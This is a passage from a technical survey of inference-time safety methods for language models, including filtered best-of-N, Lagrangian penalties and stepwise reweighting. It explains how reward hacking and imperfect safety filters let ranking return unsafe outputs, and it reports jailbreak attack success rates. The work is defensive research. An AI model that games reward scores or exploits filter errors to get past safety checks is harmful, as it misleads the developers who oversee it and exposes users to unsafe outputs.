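In a separate experiment, five language models scored the responses themselves. The table compares Safety Game with the safest of six other ways of ranking the candidates.

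| Scoring model | Unsafe probability with Safety Game | Unsafe probability with the safest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.1% | 27.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 14.2% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.7% | 30.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.3% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.5% | 22.0% |

Safety Game was much safer than the alternatives with three of the models. With GPT-OSS-20B, ranking the responses by the probability the model assigned them was far safer than Safety Game, though it favoured curt refusals. With Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, Safety Game was less safe than picking each response with equal probability. The odds identity implies that its weights for unsafe responses were on average about 1.6 times those for safe ones. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute this to poorly calibrated scores in very small models. The cap could not prevent it because the program used the same scores to determine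 which mixtures were safe.

The method refused few ordinary requests. In a test of 100 prompts that were harmless or only touched on sensitive subjects such as medicine, it returned the refusal for three prompts where ranking by helpfulness alone gave a real answer.

### One price for risk on every prompt

Safety Game solves a new program for each prompt. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, instead set one price for risk and apply it to every prompt. Their method, LARA, gives each response the score

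r − λ × c,

where r is a helpfulness score, c is a cost score for harm, and λ is the price, or multiplier. In best-of-N sampling, this combined score replaces the usual one.

Chittepu and colleagues maximise average helpfulness with a cap on average cost and a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base distribution. For a given λ, the best solution weights the base probability of each response by e^((r − λc)/β), where r is the response's helpfulness, c is its cost, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. Raising λ never increases the average cost under these weights, so a computer can find the right value by repeatedly halving the search range. They did this with 2,000 prompts and 20 responses to each. Because users' prompts may differ from the calibration prompts, they repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data and chose a cautious λ near the top of the resulting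 range.

The cap applies to the average over prompts, so it doesn't limit the risk on any particular one. Because λ is fixed, a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh any amount of risk. In the home-chemistry example, with λ at 0.2 per percentage point of risk, the baking-soda experiment scores 6 − 0.4 = 5.6 and the detailed guide scores 10 − 6.4 = 3.6, so the system returns the experiment. Suppose another prompt has a similar safe answer and a dangerous one with a helpfulness of 20 and a risk of 60%. The dangerous answer scores 20 − 12 = 8, so the system returns it whenever both are available.

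In the experiments, LARA met its cap on average. For the small model Llama-3.2-3B, a cap of −4 led to a λ of about 0.6, and best-of-20 had an average cost of −4.13. Tightening the cap to −4.5 raised λ to 17, and no value of λ could meet a cap of −5. The caps and costs are on the scale of a cost model's raw output, which is neither a probability nor the logarithm of one. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model on comparisons between pairs of responses, which determine how far apart two responses to the same prompt should score but not where zero should be. They used a cap of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for a Qwen model because the two models started with different average costs, and neither cap corresponds to a known chance of harm.

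The measured benefit also depends on the judge. When a separate pair of reward and cost models scored Llama's responses, the calibrated λ made them much less harmful than selection for helpfulness alone. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same kinds of output, changing λ made little difference. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini tends to rate overall quality instead of judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately, since its two ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. That may explain the result, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings still don't confirm the reduction in harm.

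The multiplier also depends on the number of candidates drawn. Chittepu and colleagues advise drawing at least as many as in the calibration, because with fewer candidates the rule can't shift outputs as far from the base model's.

### A penalty that limits each response

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, limit the cost of the response that the system returns, without averaging over a mixture or over prompts. Their best-of-N rule chooses the candidate with the highest value of

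r − λ × max(c − d, 0),

where d is the highest acceptable cost. Responses within the limit compete on helpfulness alone, and those above it pay a penalty that grows with the excess.

Suppose helpfulness scores lie between −R and R. Pandit and colleagues state that if at least one candidate has a cost of at most d and λ is at least R / ε, then the chosen response has a cost of at most d + ε. They argue that any response with a cost above d + ε scores less than R − λε, which is at most zero, and so scores lower than the safe candidate. This argument assumes that the safe candidate's helpfulness score is not negative, which their conditions do not require.

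The stated result can fail when R = 10, d = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and λ = 100. A safe candidate with a helpfulness of −5 scores −5, while a riskier one with a helpfulness of 10 and a cost of 0.62 scores 10 − 12 = −2. The rule therefore returns the riskier candidate, although its cost is above d + ε = 0.6. Doubling the minimum λ to 2R / ε fixes the proof, because every response with a cost above d + ε then scores below −R, the lowest score a safe candidate can have.

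A sufficiently large λ in LARA's formula would give the same guarantee. However, LARA also penalizes cost below the limit, so it would almost always return the candidate with the lowest cost, however unhelpful. Pandit and colleagues' penalty instead treats all responses within the limit as equally safe. With a very large λ, their method acts like a filter followed by a ranking by helpfulness, except that it still returns a response when every candidate exceeds the limit.

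The guarantee therefore depends on having a safe candidate. Adding a standard refusal provides one, as long as the cost model rates it as safe. The guarantee also depends on the cost model's accuracy, since the limit applies to the estimated cost. On 1,000 labelled examples, one version of Pandit and colleagues' cost model rated 8 of 534 unsafe responses as safe and 22 of 466 safe responses as unsafe. In another test, on responses from a model that they had retrained for safety, it rated 898 as safe, but human reviewers judged 56 of these (6.2%) to be unsafe.

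Pandit and colleagues tested the selection rule on 80 prompts with ten responses each. A human reviewer judged 76 of the 80 selected responses safe, compared with 49 for an earlier system called Safe-RLHF. But the two systems generated responses with differently trained models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of selection. In a separate test with other prompts, 93.6% of single responses from the retrained model were safe, close to the 95% for best-of-ten, so most of the improvement may have come from the retraining.

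## Ranking by helpfulness after a safety filter

A safety filter usually lets several responses through. Choosing among them at random would often return a mediocre answer, so a typical system returns the one with the highest helpfulness score. Researchers call this procedure constrained best-of-N, where N is the number of responses drawn before filtering. The system abstains if the filter rejects all of them.

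Unsafe responses that the filter wrongly accepts stay in the pool with the safe ones. If the output is picked at random, the chance that it is unsafe depends only on how common these responses are in the pool. If the output is the response ranked most helpful, the chance also depends on how the helpfulness model scores them, and a model that favors detailed compliance may score them highly. If it does, a larger pool makes an unsafe output more likely, even with the same filter.

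### What ranking does without a filter

Best-of-N makes a response at most N times as likely as it was in the base distribution. A response must be drawn before it can be selected, and N draws are at most N times as likely to include it as a single draw. For example, if the base model gives an unsafe response 0.1% of the time, best-of-N with ten draws gives one at most 1% of the time. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses this cap to bound the damage that a faulty score can do.

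Beirami and colleagues proved that the divergence from the base model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 nats at N = 10 and 4.5 nats at N = 256. The divergence is close to this bound when each response is so improbable that the pool rarely contains duplicates, as with most long answers.

The benefit grows much more slowly than the divergence. Suppose the system compares its chosen response with one fresh draw from the base model. If there are no ties, all N + 1 draws are equally likely to have the highest score, so the chosen response wins N/(N + 1) of the time. That is 91% at N = 10 and 99.6% at N = 256, so the extra 246 draws add less than nine points to the win rate while more than tripling the divergence. The win rate is based on the same score as the ranking, so it doesn't measure whether the chosen responses are better by any other standard.

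### When more draws stop helping

The highest score in a large pool often belongs to a response that the scoring model has overrated. Economists call this effect the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. As the number of sampled responses, N, grows, the true quality of the top-scoring response often rises at first and then falls while its score keeps rising. This failure is called reward hacking or over-optimisation.

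Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-N falls short of an ideal selection rule. Let ε be the typical error of the score (the root of its mean squared error) on responses from the base model, and let C measure how strongly the ideal rule concentrates on a few responses. With quality scaled from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

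C / N + ε × √N

As N grows, the first term falls because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response, but the second term rises because the pool is also more likely to contain an overrated one. With C = 10 and ε = 0.001, the sum is 0.11 at N = 100, 0.04 at N = 1,000 and 0.10 at N = 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the shortfall does grow roughly as the second term, ε√N.

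Even with the best N, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), whereas a better method achieves order ε. For ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001. Best-of-N matches the better rate if the ideal rule never multiplies any response's probability by a large factor. This is often true when answers are simply right or wrong. It would also be true for a score that estimated safety, because the safe-only distribution multiplies every safe response's probability by the same factor, 1/(1 − p). A helpfulness score does not estimate safety, so the guarantee does not cover the risk of ranking by it.

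In Huang and colleagues' experiments, whether ranking helped depended on the quality of the score. They drew 8,192 answers per school mathematics problem from the small model Phi-3-Mini and ranked them with each of four reward models, which score answers. Compared with drawing a single answer, accuracy was 5.6% lower with the smallest reward model and 13.1% higher with the largest.

Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N by using a different measure of success, which is how often the chosen response is truly better than one from the base model. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by this measure up to a logarithmic factor, though reward hacking still occurs if N is too large. The measure suits chat quality better than safety, because a slightly dull response and one that explains how to make a poison can each count as a single loss.

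A developer who raises N until quality starts to fall may not find the best N, because true quality under best-of-N can change direction more than once as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that quality changes direction at most once, whatever the relation between score and quality, but this is too broad. Suppose a response is safe if its score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and unsafe otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a safe response 40% of the time with one draw, 61% with three, 5% with 50 and 63% with 1,000, so the curve turns twice. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-N if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises.

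Khalaf and colleagues also generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality for the highest-scoring 5%. From about 50 draws onwards, a softer rule that sometimes picked lower-scoring responses achieved 10% higher true quality than best-of-N. With 50 draws, the highest-scoring response comes from the faulty top 5% about 92% of the time, so best-of-N usually picks a response with a misleading score even though the score is reliable for most responses.

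*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that averaging several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

### Safe and unsafe survivors

Wachi and colleagues call it safety hacking when a system that filters and then ranks returns a false acceptance.

Their analysis compares two groups, the safe survivors and the unsafe survivors. Choose any score as a threshold. Let a be the chance that a single draw is a safe survivor scoring above it, and b the chance that a single draw is an unsafe survivor scoring above it. If the pool contains no safe survivor above the threshold and at least one unsafe survivor above it, the unsafe one must win. Therefore

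unsafe probability ≥ (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N

Conversely, if the pool contains a safe survivor above the threshold and no unsafe one, the system must return a safe response. This gives the upper limit

unsafe probability ≤ 1 − (1 − b)^N + (1 − a − b)^N

Both limits hold for every threshold, so one can try many and keep the tightest.

Suppose 1% of draws are unsafe survivors that score higher than any safe survivor can. Setting the threshold at the highest possible safe score gives a = 0 and b = 0.01. The lower limit is then 1 − 0.99^N, as in the earlier case with two possible responses, so the unsafe probability is at least 15% at N = 16, 63% at N = 100, and 99% at N = 500. If another 0.1% of draws were safe survivors above the same threshold, the lower and upper limits on the unsafe probability at N = 100 would be 57% and 96%.

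In a pool of N responses, an average of N × a safe ones and N × b unsafe ones pass the filter and score above the threshold. If the unsafe average is at least 3 and the safe average is at most 0.1, the probability of an unsafe output is at least 0.9 × (1 − e⁻³), or about 86%. If the safe average is at least 3 and the unsafe average is at most 0.1, that probability is at most 0.1 + e⁻³, or about 15%. A developer who has labelled and scored a large sample of responses could estimate these averages before deciding how many to draw.

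For a very large pool, only the extreme top of the ranking matters. If unsafe responses make up 10/11 of the survivors above every sufficiently high score, the probability of an unsafe output approaches 10/11, however rare unsafe responses are among all survivors. Wachi and colleagues prove that this probability approaches 1 if the score threshold can be raised as N grows so that the expected number of safe survivors above it shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit.

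High average accuracy in both the filter and the helpfulness model doesn't prevent this failure. If unsafe outputs that pass the filter make up a fraction ε of all draws and score higher than every safe output, about 3/ε draws give a 95% chance of selecting an unsafe one. If the filter wrongly accepts one in 10,000 draws, that takes about 30,000 draws. Both models' average errors can approach zero as ε shrinks, but the failure still occurs at a larger number of draws.

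### Why the spread of the scores matters

Earlier research on best-of-N examined whether the scoring error has a heavy enough upper tail to ruin the selection. The heavier this tail, the more common extremely high errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports a simulation in which each response's score was its true value plus an independent random error, with pools of up to 65,536 responses. When the errors followed a normal distribution, which has a light tail, the winner's true value kept rising with N. When both the errors and the true values had heavy tails, it sometimes failed to rise. With the heaviest-tailed error tested, a Lévy distribution, selection never raised the winner's true value.

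*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that if the chance of a score above x falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to scale, for some positive θ, then the winner's expected score grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ). Best-of-N therefore avoids the most severe form of over-optimisation for this broad family of scores.

Neither result protects a filtered system. The highest score may grow slowly and still belong to an unsafe response, and the helpfulness model's errors may be larger for unsafe responses than for safe ones. Wachi and colleagues prove that even normally distributed errors lead to near-certain failure as the number of responses grows, if the errors have a larger spread among the unsafe responses that pass the filter and true helpfulness varies within a limited range. The largest of n normal errors with standard deviation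 σ is roughly σ × √(2 log n), so having fewer unsafe responses than safe ones reduces the largest unsafe error only slightly. Because σ is larger for unsafe responses, the gap between the largest unsafe and safe errors keeps growing with n and eventually exceeds any fixed advantage the safe responses have in true helpfulness.

Their simulation from the earlier discussion of random picks, which has 39 safe survivors for every unsafe one, illustrates this. Safe survivors have a true helpfulness of 0.8 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, while the figures for unsafe survivors are 0.2 and 1. The unsafe share of returned responses rose from 2.3% at N = 1 to 99.96% at N = 8,192, and average true helpfulness fell from 0.79 to 0.20. With 8,192 draws, the top score is typically about 1.5 among safe survivors and 2.6 among unsafe ones. By a rough calculation from the same settings, the unsafe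 share is already about 14% at 100 draws and two-thirds at 1,000.

When the unsafe scores had a standard deviation of 0.2, the same as the safe scores, the unsafe share fell to zero by N = 32 and was still zero at N = 8,192, because the safe responses were more numerous and more helpful. Raising only the unsafe scores' standard deviation to 0.6 made the unsafe share 70% at N = 8,192. Drawing many responses is therefore harmful only when the score sometimes overrates unsafe ones.

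### The experiment with language models

Wachi and colleagues then tested real models. They took 893 harmful prompts from three public collections (JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench), using 179 for calibration and the other 714 for testing. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 responses to each prompt, or 228,608 in all. The filter, Llama Guard 3, accepted a response if it estimated at least a 95% chance that the response was safe. The researchers used a separate classifier from the HarmBench project to determine which responses were actually unsafe.

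For the ranking, they compared two reward models, Beaver and Skywork, on the same responses with the same filter decisions and labels. The table shows the share of returned responses that the judge labelled unsafe, split by cause. Either every response that passed the filter was unsafe, so any selection rule would fail, or some were safe but an unsafe one ranked above them.

| | One draw | 256 draws, Beaver | 256 draws, Skywork |
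|---|---|---|---|
| All unsafe selections | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Only unsafe survivors | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Unsafe outranks safe | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Drawing more samples made it more likely that at least one safe response survived the filter. With a single draw, every failure is a case where the only survivor is unsafe. With 256 draws, nearly every pool contained a safe survivor, and failures where all survivors were unsafe fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. However, the ranking sometimes placed an unsafe survivor above a safe one. These failures more than cancelled the gain when Beaver ranked the responses, but only partly cancelled it with Skywork, which left the system safer than a single draw. Picking a survivor at random kept the failure rate close to that of a single draw.

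The two models' training may explain the difference. Beaver comes from Safe RLHF, a research programme that trains one model on helpfulness labels and another on harm labels, as Chittepu and colleagues describe. The helpfulness model is meant to work alongside the harm model, and little in its training would lower the score of a helpful answer to a dangerous question. Skywork is a general-purpose reward model, and ordinary human preferences may already penalise harmful answers. Wachi and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they did find, as the theory predicts, that the upper tail was heavier for unsafe survivors under Beaver and for safe survivors under Skywork.

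The result was weaker when they replaced Llama Guard with ShieldGemma. With Beaver ranking the responses, unsafe selections rose from 12.1% to 14.8%. This rise is less certain because the standard errors were 1.0 and 1.3 points, although both figures come from the same prompts. When both safe and unsafe responses in a pool passed the filter, an unsafe one ranked first 35% of the time.

These percentages exclude abstentions. With ShieldGemma, the system abstained on 14.2% of requests with one draw and 1.3% with 256 draws. Unsafe outputs therefore rose by more than 2.7 points as a share of all requests, probably from about 10% to nearly 15%.

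The HarmBench classifier, which served as the judge, can also be wrong, so some responses that passed Llama Guard but that it labeled harmful may have been harmless. Wachi and colleagues do not treat its labels as ground truth, and they also had GPT-5 mini rate how well each response combined safety with usefulness. When responses were ranked by Beaver's score, this rating fell as N grew, even though the Beaver score rose.

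Skywork's good result at 256 draws may not hold at 10,000. If unsafe responses have the heavier tail on 5% of prompts, the overall unsafe rate must reach at least 5% as the number of draws grows, whatever happens on the other prompts.

### Limiting concentration

Since ranking does its damage by piling probability on a few top-scoring responses, one remedy is to limit how far it can do so. Let g(y) be the probability of response y under a random pick from the survivors, and q(y) its probability under the selection rule in use. Wachi and colleagues measure concentration by

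C = Σ q(y)² / g(y)

The concentration C equals 1 if the rule picks at random and grows as the rule favours fewer responses. C − 1 is the chi-squared divergence. For best-of-N among N distinct survivors, C is N² / (2N − 1), or roughly N/2, so ranking 256 survivors gives a concentration of about 128.

Let κ be the unsafe share of accepted responses, which is the risk of a random pick. Wachi and colleagues prove that every rule satisfies

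|unsafe probability − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

This is the covariance limit applied to the survivors, because the weights q(y)/g(y) have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(C − 1). If κ is 2% and C is 2, the right-hand side is √(0.02 × 0.98), or 14%, so the unsafe probability is at most 16%. The formula does not depend on N, so a system that keeps C at 2 can draw any number of responses without exceeding 16%.

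A rule can reach this limit by multiplying the probability of every unsafe survivor by 8 and that of every safe one by about 0.86, which gives a concentration of exactly 2 and an unsafe probability of 16%. A cap on C alone therefore allows an eightfold increase in risk when unsafe survivors are rare.

To stay within such a limit while still favouring helpful responses, Wachi and colleagues use a method they call constrained pessimistic sampling. It maximises the average helpfulness score minus a penalty of (β/2) × (C − 1). The solution gives each survivor the weight

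w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − λ) / β),

where r(y) is the helpfulness score, clipped to a fixed range so that no single score can be enormous. The system sets λ so that the average weight is 1, then draws a survivor at random in proportion to the weights. Survivors that score below λ have no chance, and above λ the weight rises in a straight line.

The table shows four equally common survivors with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

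| Score | Random pick | β = 3 | β = 1 | Highest score wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 20.8% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 29.2% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 3 | 25% | 37.5% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Concentration C | 1 | 1.14 | 1.83 | 4 |

If the top-scoring response that passes the filter is unsafe, plain ranking always returns it, while the method with β = 3 returns it 37.5% of the time. The method also returns the top-scoring response less often than plain ranking when that response is the best safe answer, which reduces helpfulness considerably.

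With clipped scores that span a range R, the concentration is at most 1 + R/β. For R = β this gives C ≤ 2 and, by the general formula, the same 16% limit for κ = 2%. The true limit for this method is much lower, because Wachi and colleagues prove that no single weight exceeds 1 + R/β. The unsafe probability therefore cannot exceed κ × (1 + R/β), which is 4% here. They do not use this fact in their published safety bound, but this simpler limit is tighter than theirs whenever unsafe survivors are rare.

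Sriraman and Block propose an even simpler rule: pick at random from the top 1/M of the pool by score. In a large pool, this multiplies any response's probability by at most about M. If κ = 2% for the survivors, picking from the top half (M = 2) keeps the unsafe probability to at most about 4%, however many responses the system draws.

In Wachi and colleagues' simulation, where the clipped scores ranged from 0 to 4, the pessimistic method with β = 1 kept the unsafe share between 1.5% and 2.4% at every pool size, while plain ranking reached 99.96%. Smaller values of β gave less protection because they bring the method closer to plain ranking. At N = 8,192, the unsafe share was 4.2% with β = 0.1 and 15.2% with β = 0.02.

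The chi-squared approach comes from Huang and colleagues, who developed it for ranking without a filter. They prove that it achieves the best possible order of error with a suitable β, and that for any fixed β, quality stays above a guaranteed level however large N becomes. On the mathematics problems where the weakest reward model reduced accuracy by 5.6%, their method kept accuracy about level with that of a single answer (+0.9%). With the strongest reward model, it gained 12.4%, compared with 13.1% for best-of-N. On other tests, the difference between the two methods was often within the margin of error.

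The linear weights also take less computing than the usual exponential weights. Sampling from a weighted distribution by redrawing takes more draws as the largest weight grows. When R/β is 10, linear weights never exceed 11, but exponential weights can differ by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000.

### What a limit cannot repair

Limiting concentration controls how far a rule can depart from a random pick among the outputs that pass the filter, but a random pick already has risk κ. Only a better filter or a safer model can lower κ.

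Wachi and colleagues bound κ using the filter's mean squared error. The correct safety score for an unsafe response is zero, so each false acceptance is an error at least as large as the passing threshold. If the mean squared error is 0.01, the threshold is 0.95 and half of all draws pass, κ is at most 0.01 / (0.95² × 0.5), or 2.2%. If only 5% of draws pass, the bound rises to 22%. The guarantee is therefore weakest on prompts where the filter rejects almost all responses.

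Limiting concentration also weakens a ranking that happens to favour safe responses. With Skywork and 256 draws, the pessimistic method returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain ranking. Its guarantee limits the harm from a bad helpfulness score, but the method loses part of the benefit of a good one. Sriraman and Block found a similar weakness in theory, constructing cases where the chi-squared method's shortfall from the ideal win rate is many times that of their top-1/M rule.

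A developer who knew which way the score erred could decide whether to rank by it or select more cautiously. HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best setting from a sample of responses with both scores and trusted quality ratings. For safety, the sample would have to include the rare unsafe responses with the highest scores. If these make up 0.1% of draws, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case the score would look harmless. Best-of-1,000 would still return one 63% of the time if they outscored everything else.

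These limits all assume that the system draws responses independently, then filters and ranks them once. Many agents instead revise a draft after seeing its score, or extend only the most promising of several partial answers. Wachi and colleagues did not measure the effect of such searches, but suggest that they could find the filter's mistakes faster than independent draws do, because each step moves towards responses that the two models score highly.

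## When safe candidates are rare or missing

Selection can return a safe response only if the candidate set contains one. The probability that it contains one is called coverage, and it equals 1 − p^N for N independent draws, where p is the probability that a single draw is unsafe. On most prompts, a few draws bring coverage close to 100%. On hostile prompts, which attackers write to elicit unsafe outputs, coverage can stay low even after hundreds of draws, so even a perfect selector often fails. A system can address this by changing the distribution it draws from or by intervening while the model is still generating a response.

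### How many draws a hostile prompt needs

The table gives the lowest possible risk, p^N, for a system that must answer. A selector achieves this risk if it never misclassifies an unsafe response as safe.

| Base unsafe probability | Lowest risk with 20 draws | Lowest risk with 256 draws | Draws needed for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 4 |
| 90% | 12% | under 0.001% | 44 |
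| 99% | 82% | 7.6% | 459 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 77% | 4,603 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | impossible |

When safe responses are rare, reducing the risk to 1% takes about 4.6 / (1 − p) draws, where p is the probability that a draw is unsafe. If safe responses become ten times rarer, it takes about ten times as many draws. When p is 99%, a real selector also has to reject about 99 unsafe draws for every safe one, and the imperfect tests discussed earlier let some of the unsafe draws through.

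### Why averages hide the problem

Suppose one prompt in ten has no safe responses at all, and the model responds unsafely 2% of the time on the others. The average unsafe probability is then 11.8%. No number of draws can bring this average below 10%, because the prompts with no safe responses stay at 100%. If every prompt instead had an unsafe probability of 11.8%, three draws could reduce the risk to 0.16%.

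The average of p^N over prompts is at least (average p)^N, and it can be much higher even if every prompt has some chance of a safe draw. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, the average limit is 1 / (N + 1), or 4.8% for 20 draws. Using the average p of 50% for every prompt would give a limit of about one in a million.

Testing each prompt separately helps, but it takes many draws to identify a prompt that yields few or no safe responses. A prompt with p = 99% produces 20 unsafe responses in a row 82% of the time, so 20 failures are weak evidence that no safe response exists. It takes 299 consecutive failures to conclude with 95% confidence that p is above 99%.

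### A safety phrase compared with more candidates

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read images and write out their reasoning before answering. Training these models to reason had made them easier to attack. In a collection of attacks called Hades, 69% succeeded against one of these models, R1-Onevision, compared with 19% against the model it was built from.

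On three such models, the researchers drew up to 20 candidates for the next step of reasoning and kept the one that a safety classifier scored highest. The score stayed below their safety threshold even with 20 candidates. When they added the phrase "Wait, think safely" to the text before drawing candidates, the score crossed the threshold with as few as two.

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that safe steps still exist but have almost no probability under attack. Twenty draws are too few to show how small that probability is, since they would usually miss a safe step with a 1% chance of being drawn. The threshold is also only a rough guide to safety, because in a separate test GPT-4 judged about 90% of the responses above it to be safe.

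Their full system, SafeThink, adds the phrase only when a step scores below the threshold, and then draws three candidates. On average across the models, the share of attacks that produced at least one harmful response out of three fell from 44.0% to 5.3%. Accuracy on visual mathematics problems hardly changed (63.51% and 63.46%). Intervening in the first three steps was usually enough. The researchers chose the phrase using 500 examples from the four attack collections they also used for testing, so it may work less well against other attacks.

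Unlike selection, the phrase changes the base distribution, and therefore p, because it becomes part of the model's input. If it lowers the unsafe probability of a step from 99% to 40%, the chance that two draws are both unsafe falls from 98% to 16%. In principle, reweighting the original distribution could produce the same change by favouring safe steps over unsafe ones by a factor of about 150. But 82% of the time, a system with 20 draws from the original distribution would have no safe step to favour, so the weights would not help.

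The wording also matters. Phrases that told the model to think again without mentioning safety left the score below the threshold.

### Separating the phrase from the draws

*SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two remedies and measured what each contributed. The system builds on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model writes each segment of a response and a larger target model checks it. SafeSpec adds a small classifier that scores each segment's safety from the target model's internal state. If the score is too low, the system deletes the segment and inserts a sentence telling the model to check for harm and refuse if it finds any. It then draws 20 new segments and keeps the one with the highest safety score.

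The table shows the results for the target model Qwen3-32B, averaged over seven methods of attack.

| Version | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65% | 1% |
| 20 draws without the sentence | 44% | 6% |
| Sentence with a single draw | 27% | 8% |
| Sentence and 20 draws | 7% | 10% |
| Refusal as soon as a segment scores too low | 1% | 73% |

The sentence alone prevented more attacks than the 20 draws alone. The pattern was the same for a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, where 51% of attacks succeeded without a defence, 45% with only the draws, 16% with only the sentence and 7% with both.

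Xu and colleagues explain the combination with the coverage formula. If each new segment has a chance p_safe of passing the classifier, the chance that at least one of K segments passes is 1 − (1 − p_safe)^K. With 20 draws, this chance is 18% if p_safe is 1% and 96% if p_safe is 15%. Extra draws therefore help most once the sentence has made safe segments fairly common. Deleting the flagged segment also raises p_safe, because a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it.

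The last row shows how often the classifier raises false alarms. A long response has many segments, and one mistaken score is enough to trigger a refusal. Redrawing gives a harmless request another chance to be answered, but it also lets a few more attacks succeed. SafeSpec does not guarantee a safe result, because it keeps the best of the 20 segments even if all of them score badly, and it stops intervening after a fixed number of retries.

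On ordinary reasoning problems, SafeSpec ran about twice as fast as the target model alone, since it intervened only 0.04 times per prompt. Under attack, it intervened 3.8 times per prompt and ran at 0.87 times the normal speed. The classifier's training data included prompts made with one of the seven attack methods, so that method is a weaker test of SafeSpec.

### Reweighting each word as the model writes

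Both systems judge a partial response by how safe it looks. A more exact approach is to ask how likely it is to end safely. Let h(text) be the chance that the unmodified model, continuing from that text, finishes with a safe response. To draw from the safe-only distribution, a system multiplies the probability of each possible next word v by the chance of ending safely after it, then rescales:

q(v | text) = p(v | text) × h(text + v) / h(text)

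*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that this rule, which follows from Bayes' rule, works for any requirement on a finished output. Real systems apply it to tokens or to longer pieces of text.

Suppose a response can open with one of two equally likely words. After the first, 90% of continuations are safe, and after the second, 50%. Multiplying each word's probability by its share of safe continuations gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing each result by their sum, 0.70, gives new probabilities of 64% for the first word and 36% for the second. Redrawing whole responses until one is safe would produce the same split.

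The two methods agree in general because the intermediate values of h cancel when we multiply the rule's probabilities for each word in a response. This leaves the response's base probability times h(finished response) / h(empty text). The numerator is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, and the denominator is 1 − p, so the result is the safe-only distribution.

A simpler filter blocks a word only when no safe ending remains. In the example, it would leave both openings at 50%, since each can still end safely. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026), which deals with output that must follow a grammar, proves that such blocking gives the right distribution only if every allowed word has the same chance of a valid ending. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an extreme case in which 17 of the 32 five-digit binary strings are valid. One valid string begins with 0 and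 16 begin with 1. Each valid string should have a probability of 1/17, but blocking gives the one that begins with 0 a probability of 1/2.

The distortion affects safety if the final check is imperfect. Suppose a test accepts every safe ending and 10% of unsafe ones. If the system redraws the whole response until it passes, 4.1% of the returned responses are unsafe. If it keeps the opening word and redraws only the ending, 5.1% are unsafe, because more of the returned responses have the riskier opening.

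### What the stepwise rule saves, and what it cannot do

Redrawing a whole response throws away everything written before the mistake. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the advantage of working step by step can grow exponentially with response length. For example, if a response has 20 sentences, each with an independent 50% chance of being safe, the whole response is safe about once in a million attempts. A system that redraws each sentence until it is safe needs two attempts per sentence on average, or 40 sentences in total.

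The saving is smaller when safety depends on one early token. If a model refuses a hostile request only when its response begins with "Sorry", and this happens 1% of the time, a system that draws openings at random still needs 100 attempts on average, although each attempt is short. A system with access to the token probabilities can raise the probability of "Sorry" directly, without having to draw it first.

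However, the rule cannot create a safe ending where none exists, and it requires a value for h, which is usually too hard to compute exactly. *ProbGuard* (2026) describes estimating h by having the model complete the text many times and a judge count the unsafe results. The coverage problem recurs here on hostile prompts. If 1% of continuations are safe, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 completions will be safe, in which case the estimate of h is zero.

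A predictor trained on other prompts avoids the need for these repeated completions. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tests one that uses the internal state of the model Ling-3.0-flash as it generates text. The researchers took 500 partial responses that were still safe and had the model complete each one eight times. About 2% of completions were unsafe for the partial responses with the lowest predicted risk, compared with 43% for those with the highest. The predictor must therefore have detected something other than harmful text already in the response.

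They then used it to select continuations. They sampled 24 continuations of 64 tokens from each of 16 partial responses that could turn out safe or unsafe, and discarded the continuations with the highest predicted risk.

| Share of continuations discarded | Unsafe completions with random discarding | Unsafe completions with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 76% | 53% |
| 90% | about 76% | 22% |

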